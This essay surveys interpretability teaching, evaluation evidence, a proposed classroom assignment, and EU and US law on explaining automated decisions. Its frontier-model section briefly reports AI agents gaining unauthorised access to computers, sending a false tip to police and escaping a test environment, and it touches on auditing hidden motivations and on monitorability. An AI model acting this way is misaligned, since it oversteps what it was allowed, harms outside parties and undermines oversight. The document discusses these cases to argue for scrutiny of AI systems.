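Stanford first taught CS 221M, its course on mechanistic interpretability, in spring 2026. More than 200 people applied, far more than the staff had expected. The course starts with five weeks of lectures built around notebooks, which cover topics such as probes, steering and causal tests of activations. It then has four weeks of guest lectures and a week of presentations.

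Under Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, participation counts for 25% of the grade and the final project for 75%. Students, usually in groups of two or three with an experienced researcher as adviser, recreate a key figure from a published paper and explain the motivation, methods and analysis behind it in a written walk-through. The staff check whether the group reproduced the figure and whether another student on the course could follow the explanation. This is a sensible exercise for future researchers, because they know what result to expect. But they are writing for someone who has attended the same lectures. The students in the eye-screening experiments could probably have satisfied such a reader, but almost none managed to write for a patient.

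Northeastern University's seminar *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) combines the two kinds of teaching. It begins with methods for studying activations, then turns to experiments on whether explanations help people. For each session, one student summarises the research, a second presents its strengths and a third criticises it. This work counts for 40% of the grade, participation for 10% and a group research project for 50%. The reading list includes results that should make students cautious, such as evidence that sparse autoencoders can find seemingly interpretable features even in a model with random weights.

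A second course at Northeastern University (2026) puts a doctoral student from another field in a team with computer science students and a mentor from a research lab. The team studies how a language model represents a concept from that field and tries to write a publishable paper. Each week the students learn a method and report on their project. The computer science students therefore have to explain their work regularly to someone from another field, which the Stanford project does not require. The university has invited students to join a study of what they learn, which could produce better evidence than a satisfaction survey.

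The programme with the most detailed published results is ARENA, which trains people in London for technical work on AI safety. Its eighth round, ARENA 8.0, ran for five weeks in May and June 2026. It received 571 applications, and 26 people finished. One week covered transformers and mechanistic interpretability, with new material on attribution graphs. Participants rated their skill in interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the programme and about 6.4 afterwards. Their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. Several found that week too fast, and some reported getting through only about half the material.

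Participants estimated that they would have needed 2.4 weeks to learn the interpretability material equally well on their own. One thought the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", more than the speed. This is plausible, since many people who study the programme's materials alone struggle to finish.

### The dispute over ARENA's exercises

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former participant and teaching assistant, argues that the programme teaches the wrong skills. Its exercises are small, have one right answer and come with tests that check participants' code, whereas researchers have to choose a question, design an experiment and decide what the result means. The proposal would make the current material an entry requirement and replace the teaching with four week-long research projects. It also argues that the programme's main benefit is to signal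 ability, because the people it selects would probably have done well anyway.

An ARENA organiser replied that research projects might well be more effective for people who already knew the material, but that few applicants would manage to learn it alone. The organisers had looked at borderline applicants and found that attending seemed to affect what they did later. However, the organiser conceded that having the programme's name on a CV could have caused the effect.

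Another former participant wrote that solving the exercises had done little to improve their research, and that AI coding agents could now handle many of the details. They valued the confidence and contacts more. An organiser of a shorter version of the programme disagreed that it was mostly signalling. Participants in that version had rated their gains in technical skill 9.15 out of 10 on average, much higher than they rated its value as a signal.

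The criticism seems right about what the exercises leave out, although ARENA 8.0 also included a hackathon and a week of projects. Small exercises are still a good way to learn how to patch an activation, but a developer who has to explain a wrong refund decision has no automatic check on the explanation. Courses meant to prepare people for that work need at least one task where students must find out for themselves whether they are right.

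### Why the results are weak evidence

Most published results are students' ratings of themselves. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with these. The tool it describes lets people without technical training patch activations in a language model by dragging a cell from one grid to another. The researchers randomly assigned 61 such people to this tool or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. Everyone then took a 13-question test on how these models produce text.

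| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Accuracy | 57% | 67% |
| Own rating of understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |

The two groups rated their understanding almost equally, although the PatchLens group answered noticeably fewer questions correctly. That difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The study lasted only about an hour, and its test did not require using or interpreting patching. Ratings may still be of some use, but if people can misjudge their understanding minutes after a test on it, a rise in ratings from 3.7 to 6.4 doesn't show how much they learned.

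ARENA's results show a further difficulty with self-ratings. Participants in the eighth round began with lower ratings than those in the seventh in reinforcement learning and in evaluating language models. ARENA doubts that they were weaker, and suggests that the many doctoral students among them were more aware of what they didn't know. If so, the ratings partly reflect how modest participants were. A significant minority also decided afterwards that they had underestimated themselves at the start, which would exaggerate their progress. Ratings in interpretability rose from 3.7 to 7.0 in the seventh round and by less in the eighth, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the teaching got worse.

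Selection is another problem, because fewer than one in 20 applicants to ARENA 8.0 completed it, and many already had research experience. People this able and motivated would have learned something in five weeks without the programme. ARENA's results don't include a comparison group, and nor do Edinburgh's. The two universities in the United States give no learning results on their course pages. Most importantly for employers, none of these courses has reported whether its former students build more explainable systems.

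For a better study, staff could admit qualified applicants by lottery when a course has too few places, then compare those who got in with those who didn't. Both groups would take the same practical tests before and after the course. For example, they might look for faults planted in a set of SHAP charts, then write an explanation for strangers, who would answer questions about it. Graders wouldn't know who had taken the course. If 30% of untrained people and 60% of trained people could pass such a test, the study would need roughly 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One round of ARENA is too small, but two would be enough.

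A year later, the researchers should examine a system each participant has built at work. They could check whether the team wrote an explanation requirement before choosing a model, whether it can reconstruct an old decision, and whether anyone outside the team tested the explanations. The results would be incomplete because many participants would be unable to share their employers' systems, but they would show much more directly than another questionnaire whether the courses achieve their purpose.

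### Critique, assigned audiences and practice with users

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) draw several proposals for teachers from the eye-screening experiments. Students should begin by listing their goals for an explanation, and the teacher should point out which ones conflict, such as describing the model fully and keeping the text short. After a first draft, students should return to the goals and revise. The teacher should also ask them to justify their choices, including what a SHAP chart contributes to a particular goal and how they considered the reader when choosing a word.

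They also suggest assigning different audiences to different students and comparing the results in class. This may help, but assigning an audience won't be enough by itself. In the second experiment, the researchers told students to write a handout for patients, but the explanations required knowledge of machine learning about as often as before. Any benefit would have to come from comparing the explanations and then revising them.

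The most promising proposal is adapted from medical education, where students practise explaining a diagnosis to "standardized patients", people who play a patient from a script. Nahar and colleagues want developers to have similar practice, and also to visit the places where people will use the system and interview those people. Unlike a marking scheme, an actor can respond to an explanation by looking confused or asking "So am I going blind?" This training would be expensive, particularly in a course with 200 students.

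A chatbot playing the patient would be cheaper, and they suggest this as a fallback. It is probably good enough for rehearsing an interview, but it shouldn't replace the final test, because a language model can use explanations that human readers find unclear. Nahar and colleagues also found language models unreliable at identifying the four failure modes in students' work. These proposals are reasonable and come from other fields, but none has been tried with developers.

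### A design-stage assignment

The assignment below combines these ideas with the earlier work of writing requirements and choosing a model. It is for teams of three, who would each spend about 30 hours over six weeks. The timings are estimates because nobody has tried the assignment with a class.

A council wants software to sort tenants' repair reports into urgent (repair within 24 hours) and routine (within 28 days). Tenants see the decision online, and the council's phone staff can overrule it. Each team receives 5,000 simulated reports, each with the correct decision and inputs such as the type of fault, whether the home has hot water and the ages of the people living there. The instructor doesn't supply a model, because choosing one is part of the work.

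The instructor also plants a fault in the data without telling anyone. A specialist team used to handle serious cases of damp and kept its own records, so almost all the damp in the data is minor. A model trained on this data will treat damp as routine even in a home with a sick baby. As with the asthma rule, a person who knows the subject can see the danger, but a test on held-back data will not reveal it.

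| Week | What the team does | What it hands in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interviews actors playing a tenant and a member of the phone staff | An explanation requirement for each of them |
| 2 | Trains a readable and an unreadable model, and compares them on held-back cases | A one-page argument for its choice of model and inputs |
| 3 | Runs the system on 100 new reports and drafts explanations | The drafts, and a list of goals that conflicted |
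| 4 | Criticises another team's drafts, revises its own and checks that they are true | The revised explanations and the test results |
| 5 | Tests the explanations on six people who don't study computing | Every answer, and the changes the team made in response |
| 6 | Runs the same test for another team, and answers a complaint | The other team's results, and a reply to the complaint |

The actors' scripts include facts that the actors reveal only when asked a relevant question. The tenant has no credit on her phone and can't afford to wait on hold. The phone worker has 20 seconds to read the screen before a caller gets impatient. A team that asks the two of them only what they would like explained will miss both facts and write a requirement that doesn't account for them.

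A good requirement for the tenant might be: "When the system marks a report as routine, the confirmation screen tells the tenant which facts led to that decision and which would have made the report urgent. The text has at most 80 words and no charts, and it offers a way to reply without phoning. At least five of six readers can answer four questions about it." The team can change the requirement later, but it has to date the change and give a reason, so that it can't quietly lower the pass mark after a bad result.

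A weak explanation of a decision about a broken boiler might read, "Your report scored 0.31. Main factors: hot_water, occupant_age." A better one would be, "We plan to repair your boiler within 28 days because you still have hot water and nobody in your home is under 5 or over 70. If either of these facts is wrong or changes, reply to this message and we will look at your report again." To check this explanation, the team changes the report to say that the home has no hot water and runs the model again. The team then restores the hot water, adds a four-year-old to the household and runs it once more. The model should classify the report as urgent both times.

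In the user test, readers see the explanation without any help and then answer four questions: why the repair is routine, what would have made it urgent, what they would do if the hot water failed tonight, and whether the message means that the boiler is safe. The correct answer to the last question is that readers can't tell from the message. The test includes this question because people often read more into a clear explanation than it contains.

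Six readers are enough to find common problems. If a third of all readers would misunderstand a sentence, at least one of the six will misunderstand it 91% of the time. That is too few readers to establish how often the explanation works, though. If five of the six succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%, and the team should say so in its report.

The complaint in week 6 concerns one of the 100 decisions from week 3. By then most teams will have retrained their model at least once. Teams that saved the old model, its inputs and the text it displayed can answer the complaint in minutes. The other teams will learn which records they should have kept.

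| Part | Marks | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 15 | A tester could apply it without asking the team anything, and it reflects what the actors revealed |
| Model and inputs | 15 | The team tried a readable model fairly, and the requirement influenced its choice |
| Truth | 20 | In 50 test cases, the changes named in the explanations alter the decision, and the team finds the damp fault or describes a search that could have found it |
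| Records | 10 | The reply to the complaint is correct and describes the old decision, not what the current model would do |
| First user test | 25 | The team reports every misunderstanding and makes a sensible change in response to each |
| Second user test | 15 | All six readers answer all four questions correctly, with 2.5 marks for each reader who does |

A team can earn all 25 marks for its first user test even if the test goes badly. The eye-screening students often claimed to have met requirements they had obviously missed, and basing marks on success would encourage such claims. Marks for the second test do depend on success, so another team recruits the readers and scores their answers.

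Only 45 of the 100 marks are for the model, the truth tests and the records. *Explainability in machine learning* recommends assignments that are 60% technical work and 40% interpretation. That balance made more sense when students had to write all their own code. Now that AI agents can do most of the programming, students should be free to use them here and spend the saved time with the readers.

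A course on mechanistic interpretability could keep the same schedule but use a small open language model that answers tenants' questions about repairs. The planted fault might be a misleading label in one of the council's documents. Teams would look for the fault by editing the prompt and then patching activations. They would still have to explain the wrong answer to a tenant in 80 words.

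## Whether explainability should be a design requirement

Students write an explanation requirement because they get marks for it. Outside the classroom, lawmakers, employers and customers have to decide whether to insist on one. Some people would require explainability for every consequential decision, such as a loan or a job application. Others would require it only where a particular audience can use the explanation, or would prefer proof from testing that the system works. There is also a case for treating explainability as a research aim, because no current method can guarantee it for the largest models.

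### Four positions

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues for requiring explanations of consequential decisions. BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, says that people who can't learn how a company reached a decision can't judge whether it was justified, spot errors or discrimination, or challenge it. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) also says that people often need an explanation before they can use other rights, such as claiming compensation. The applicant whose credit file contained someone else's missed payments had a right to correct her data, but she could use it only once she knew those payments had counted against her.

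In this argument, the purpose of an explanation is to let the applicant object. It doesn't have to improve anybody's decisions, which explanations often fail to do in experiments. But BEUC expects too much when it suggests that an explanation could reveal biased training data or poor validation. An account of one refusal can't show either, so somebody also has to compare approval rates across groups and inspect the bank's test records. BEUC also hopes that having to explain decisions will deter companies from using unfair criteria. Unless somebody checks that the explanations are faithful, it won't deter a bank that refuses people because of their postcodes and tells them the reason was their income.

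One reason to require explanations only where a named audience has a use for them is that people's needs vary. Deters and colleagues point out that these needs depend on what people already know and on the situation, so someone in a hurry may be able to use only a very short explanation. They add that an explanation can reduce trust by exposing flaws in a system users had thought flawless. If the flaws are real, though, lower trust is probably a benefit. The better reason for naming an audience is that it makes the requirement testable.

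The weakness of this position is that somebody has to choose the audiences, and a team that must build the explanations has a reason to overlook readers whose questions are hard to answer. The law or the client could prevent this by requiring that people affected by a consequential decision always count as an audience, and leaving the team to identify the others. For loans, the result would be much the same as under BEUC's approach, while the developers of a music app could skip explanations that nobody would read.

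The philosopher Alex John London argued in the Hastings Center Report in 2019 that medicine should not put explanations ahead of accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. London would limit each AI system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable. In The Lancet Digital Health in 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion about explanations of individual diagnoses. A heat map on a chest X-ray may show where a model found signs of pneumonia, but not whether it responded to diseased lung, the outline of the heart or a texture produced by the scanner. They thought doctors would do better to demand thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals.

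The comparison with drugs is a good one, but regulators approve a drug after randomised trials, and few AI systems go through anything similar. Without a trial, a model that has learned a dangerous pattern can still score well on tests. The pneumonia model with the asthma rule, for example, would have scored well on past records. Banks have a related problem, since they rarely find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. Even a model that is right 95% of the time may be wrong about the applicant who is complaining.

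Proof of performance therefore seems most convincing where researchers can run trials and a professional can check the output independently. Ghassemi and colleagues also accept that explanation methods can help developers find faults and audit a system, so they disagree with supporters of explainability less than it first appears.

Those who see explainability as a research aim can point to the limits of current methods. Attribution graphs usually fail to give a satisfying explanation, and the language models that people can follow are small and expensive to run. If a law required explanations that nobody could produce, companies would have to stop using the largest models for whatever the law covered or, more probably, would submit plausible text and hope that nobody tested it.

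If an explainability requirement keeps the largest models out of some decisions, that may be the right result. A bank doesn't need one to score loans if a model that people can read predicts repayment just as well. Developers can also do much to make a system explainable without understanding the model itself. They can log an agent's steps, keep old versions and rerun a prompt with one fact changed, provided the supplier cooperates. Interpretability is still a research aim for the largest models, but that is a poor reason to deploy a system without records.

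### What the law already asks

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or put their names on them, from deployers, who use the systems in their work. A bank that builds and uses its own lending model is both. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and systems in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

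| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers must build high-risk systems that can log events automatically throughout their lifetime | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly | The same dates as Article 12 |
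| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers must explain certain decisions to people who ask | Since 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is unclear |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | Companies must give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions | Since May 2018 |
| US Regulation B | Lenders must give refused applicants the specific main reasons | Already in force |

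Articles 12 and 13 impose duties on how systems are designed. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. It also requires instructions that include, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain that output. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the ways to meet these requirements. Article 13 does not entitle a refused applicant to an explanation, because providers owe this duty to deployers.

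Article 12 leaves providers to work out most of what to log. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* links these aims to engineering practices, such as giving every dataset version and training run its own identifier. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from people not exercising oversight. For example, a log might show that a loan officer approved 200 recommendations in an hour, but not whether she opened any of the files.

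The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so Article 86 probably adds most where a person makes the final decision, such as a loan officer using a model's score.

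The dates in the table come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general application date did not change, and the law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026 unless the new regulation had postponed them.

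Even so, a bank might argue that it doesn't yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The article covers high-risk systems, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those the EU postponed to December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin, unless their designs later change significantly. A bank that launched an uninterpretable model in November 2027 and never redesigned it could therefore try to avoid the Act's explanation duties indefinitely. This gives companies a reason to launch early instead of planning explanations first. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, and the GDPR still applies to everyone.

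The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what explanation the GDPR requires for automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. The court's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Sending her the algorithm would not achieve this. The court suggested that a company could instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. According to cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a company can't rely on business secrecy to withhold information from a court or regulator,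 which must weigh the competing interests.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns someone down to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that lenders must meet these requirements even if their models are too complicated to explain.

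Regulation B doesn't prescribe a type of model, but a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse applicants unless it can identify the real reasons. The regulation is a good example of how a right to reasons can influence design. Its weakness is that the official commentary lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. "Credit card debt" may be enough, though the applicant wouldn't learn from that how much to pay off.

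The commentary also allows a lender to compare the applicant with different baselines, such as everyone who applied or people who only just qualified. As with SHAP, the choice of baseline can determine whether the same income counts for or against her, so two lenders with identical models could follow the rule honestly and give her different reasons.

A design duty and a right to an explanation can each exist without the other. A bank could buy a system that fully complies with Article 13 and still send rejected applicants a useless explanation. It could also buy a system with no explanation features and have trained staff work out the reason for each refusal. That would be acceptable if the staff could find the true reason, but they often couldn't if the model was unreadable and there were no records. BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86 because it fears the right will otherwise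 become a formality. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, which would help people who don't know they can ask.

### What explanations cost

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022) observe in *Explainable software systems* that people often overlook how explainability can harm a system's other qualities. Deters and colleagues report that a literature review by Chazette's group found that explainability could harm performance and security and raise development costs. Other researchers have raised concerns about privacy and false confidence.

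Performance can mean accuracy or speed. Readable models are often almost as accurate as unreadable ones on data in tables, but explaining an unreadable model can take a lot of computing time.

Suppose a bank refuses 3,000 loan applications a day and has to run its model 2,000 times to explain each refusal, for a total of 6 million runs. A small lending model that took a thousandth of a second per run would finish in under two hours. A language model that took two seconds per run would need almost 140 days of computing time for each day's refusals. The bank could reduce this by explaining decisions only on request, or by testing a few likely changes instead of searching thousands.

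Explanations can also help people cheat or copy a model. In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) describe attacks that use explanations to build a substitute for the original model, and warn that counterfactual explanations show an adversary which changes would produce a different output. Showing applicants those changes is largely the purpose of explaining a loan decision. If an applicant learns that she needs £5,000 less card debt and pays it off, the explanation has worked. If she might lie about her debt instead, the bank is responsible for checking it.

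Explainability is harder to require in fraud detection, because a thief who learns that the system ignores transfers below £900 will keep transfers under that amount. A bank could give investigators and auditors the full explanation and customers a limited one. Article 86 of the EU AI Act allows for exceptions to the right to an explanation under EU or national law. Copying a model usually takes many queries, so a bank can slow it down by explaining only decisions on real applications and limiting how many each person can submit.

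The privacy risks seem harder to remove. Allana and colleagues found 57 relevant articles among 1,943 studies published between 2019 and 2024. Researchers had used explanations to discover whether a person's record was in the training data, to infer sensitive facts about people and even to reconstruct a whole training set. Some of the vulnerable methods are in commercial use. The studies demonstrate what an attacker could do but do not estimate how often attacks happen. Even so, Allana and colleagues consider the problem far from solved, despite a range of defences.

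Showing people similar past cases is one of the more promising kinds of explanation, and in some experiments it was the only kind that improved their decisions. But those cases may be real people's records. A loan officer may already have permission to see old files, so the bank could show her two of them with the names removed. It shouldn't show them to an applicant, who might recognise a neighbour. A counterfactual about the applicant's own data is safer, though not free of risk.

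The development effort matters less when a system makes many decisions. If planning, building and testing the explanations took 100 person-days and a bank made 100,000 decisions a year, the work would come to less than 30 seconds per decision in the first year. For a charity that awards 200 grants a year, the same work would come to almost four hours per grant. The charity might do better to have somebody read each application and write the reasons by hand, and a sensible requirement would allow that.

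The most serious objection to explaining a model's advice to the people who act on it is that explanations can give them false confidence. In several experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A bank can test its explanations on loan officers and withhold any that have this effect. But the risk of misleading loan officers doesn't justify withholding explanations from applicants, who have already received the decision and need to know whether to contest it. A convincing but false reason could persuade applicants not to complain, and only testing explanations for faithfulness to the model protects them from this.

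### Frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies use them for many ordinary tasks, and the same arguments about records and affected people apply to those uses. But the main worry in the policy debate is whether anyone can tell when such a model is doing something dangerous, and explaining one loan refusal would not help with that.

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that advances in capability must not reduce scrutability, people's ability to examine what an AI system is doing and why. It begins with a series of incidents. OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself. Anthropic's agents ran commands on other organisations' servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of a test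 environment and hacked several companies.

Explainability helps with accountability in cases like these. A log may show which servers an agent entered, but not whether the agent mistook them for part of a test or knew they were real. The answer affects what the developer should fix, and perhaps how much blame the developer deserves for releasing the model. The agent's written reasoning is some of the best evidence available, and how developers train the agent affects how informative that reasoning is.

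Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more hopeful argument in an April 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability. He considered it unacceptable for people to remain ignorant of how such powerful systems work, and described a race between interpretability and the models' growing intelligence. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027. Amodei wanted more research and light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, but he did not propose banning models that nobody could interpret.

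Reliable detection of problems in AI models still looks distant. In Anthropic's 2026 auditing game, the automated auditor usually failed to find the hidden motivation when it had no access to the training data. That single test doesn't measure how many ordinary problems the tools would catch.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a "pragmatic" programme that no longer tries to reverse-engineer whole models. Its researchers start with a safety problem, find a task on which they can measure progress, and try simple methods first, such as reading the chain of thought. They use more complicated methods only if the simple ones don't answer the question. Earlier that year, the team had found that probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

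Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in a 2025 essay in AI Frontiers that called the search for mechanistic interpretability misguided. They think large models, like brains and the weather, are too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person could follow. They would rather study and control the broad patterns in a model's activations. The experiments with web agents partly support this view, because steering corrected far more of the invented actions than attempts to find and adjust the responsible parts did. But researchers have traced some computations, such as the steps linking Dallas to Austin, so the criticism is stronger against complete explanations than against partial ones.

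None of this makes a good case for requiring a full explanation of everything a frontier model does, but the principle that O'Keefe and Winter defend doesn't depend on such an explanation. A regulator could apply the principle by requiring developers to preserve the means of scrutiny they already have. For instance, it could require them to measure, before releasing a model, how well observers can monitor it, publish the results, and justify any decline from the previous model. OpenAI has already released much of a test suite for this purpose. The measurements are imperfect, but publishing them would at least show whether scrutiny was getting harder.

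The drawbacks of such a rule depend on why Astra is harder to monitor, which is still disputed. If greater intelligence is the only cause, developers could comply only by holding back capability until other monitors were good enough to replace written reasoning. That could delay useful work in medicine and science, and a company that did it alone would mostly lose customers to its rivals. A rule that covered every leading developer would prevent that loss of customers, but it could still delay the work.

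Under the European Union's July 2026 regulation, the AI Office can already order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to" certain AI systems and to keep the data needed to assess compliance. This covers many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep detailed logs, although the AI Office can't make them explain something that nobody understands.

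### Whether starting early is better

A duty to explain decisions becomes a design requirement only if developers have to plan for it before they build. Requiring this makes sense if early work produces better explanations or costs less than adding them later. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith cite earlier research which found that most errors and risks in system development arise during requirements analysis and are expensive. That finding is about software in general, so it suggests that explanation requirements deserve early attention but doesn't measure the benefit.

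The case is much stronger for some kinds of work than for others.

| Work | What happens if the team leaves it until later |
|---|---|
| Logging inputs, retrieved documents and approvals | The team can't recover what it failed to log |
| Recording where training data came from | Reconstruction may be impossible after the team has merged and cleaned the data |
| Getting access to old model versions from a supplier | The supplier may already have deleted them |
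| Choosing a readable model and inputs that people understand | The team has to retrain the model and repeat its tests and approvals |
| Deciding whether to reward a language model's reasoning text | Someone has to train the model again |
| Running SHAP, searching for counterfactuals or training probes | Little changes, if the team kept the model and the inputs |
| Improving the wording and layout | The work may go better, because real readers have shown what confuses them |

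Only the first three rows involve a permanent loss. The next two only add expense, and a company might reasonably accept the risk of paying more later. Suppose planning for explanations costs £20,000 at the start and £60,000 after launch. If the only difference is cost, early planning is worthwhile when the chance of needing the explanations is more than one in three. A lender will almost certainly need them, because the law requires it to give reasons, but the developers of a music app may never need them.

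Keeping the model and its inputs is especially useful because explanation methods improve. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders appeared in 2026, but researchers could use them on Gemma 3, which Google had released the year before. A bank that keeps its old model can use next year's methods to explain this year's refusals, so it doesn't need to know at the design stage which method will be best.

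Early plans can also be wrong, and the engineers who built the credit card and school systems had to revise theirs. Deters and colleagues suggest watching for signs of confusion in prototypes and again after release, when data on real use can show where people need help. An explanation requirement should therefore have a review date, because a team may otherwise spend months working to meet a requirement that addresses the wrong problem.

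Nobody seems to have directly compared planning explanations at the design stage with adding them later. The test of Explainability-by-Design had no second team adding explanations to the same system after building it. Comparing companies that already plan early with those that don't would be misleading, because the early planners are probably better organised in other ways. A fair experiment would give 20 teams the same data and the same lending task. Half would write an explanation requirement before choosing a model, and the rest would learn that they needed one only after their system worked. People who had never seen the system would then play refused applicants and test the explanations, and each team would have to explain a decision it had made months earlier. Both groups should get the same total hours, because a team with more time would probably write better explanations whenever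 it started.
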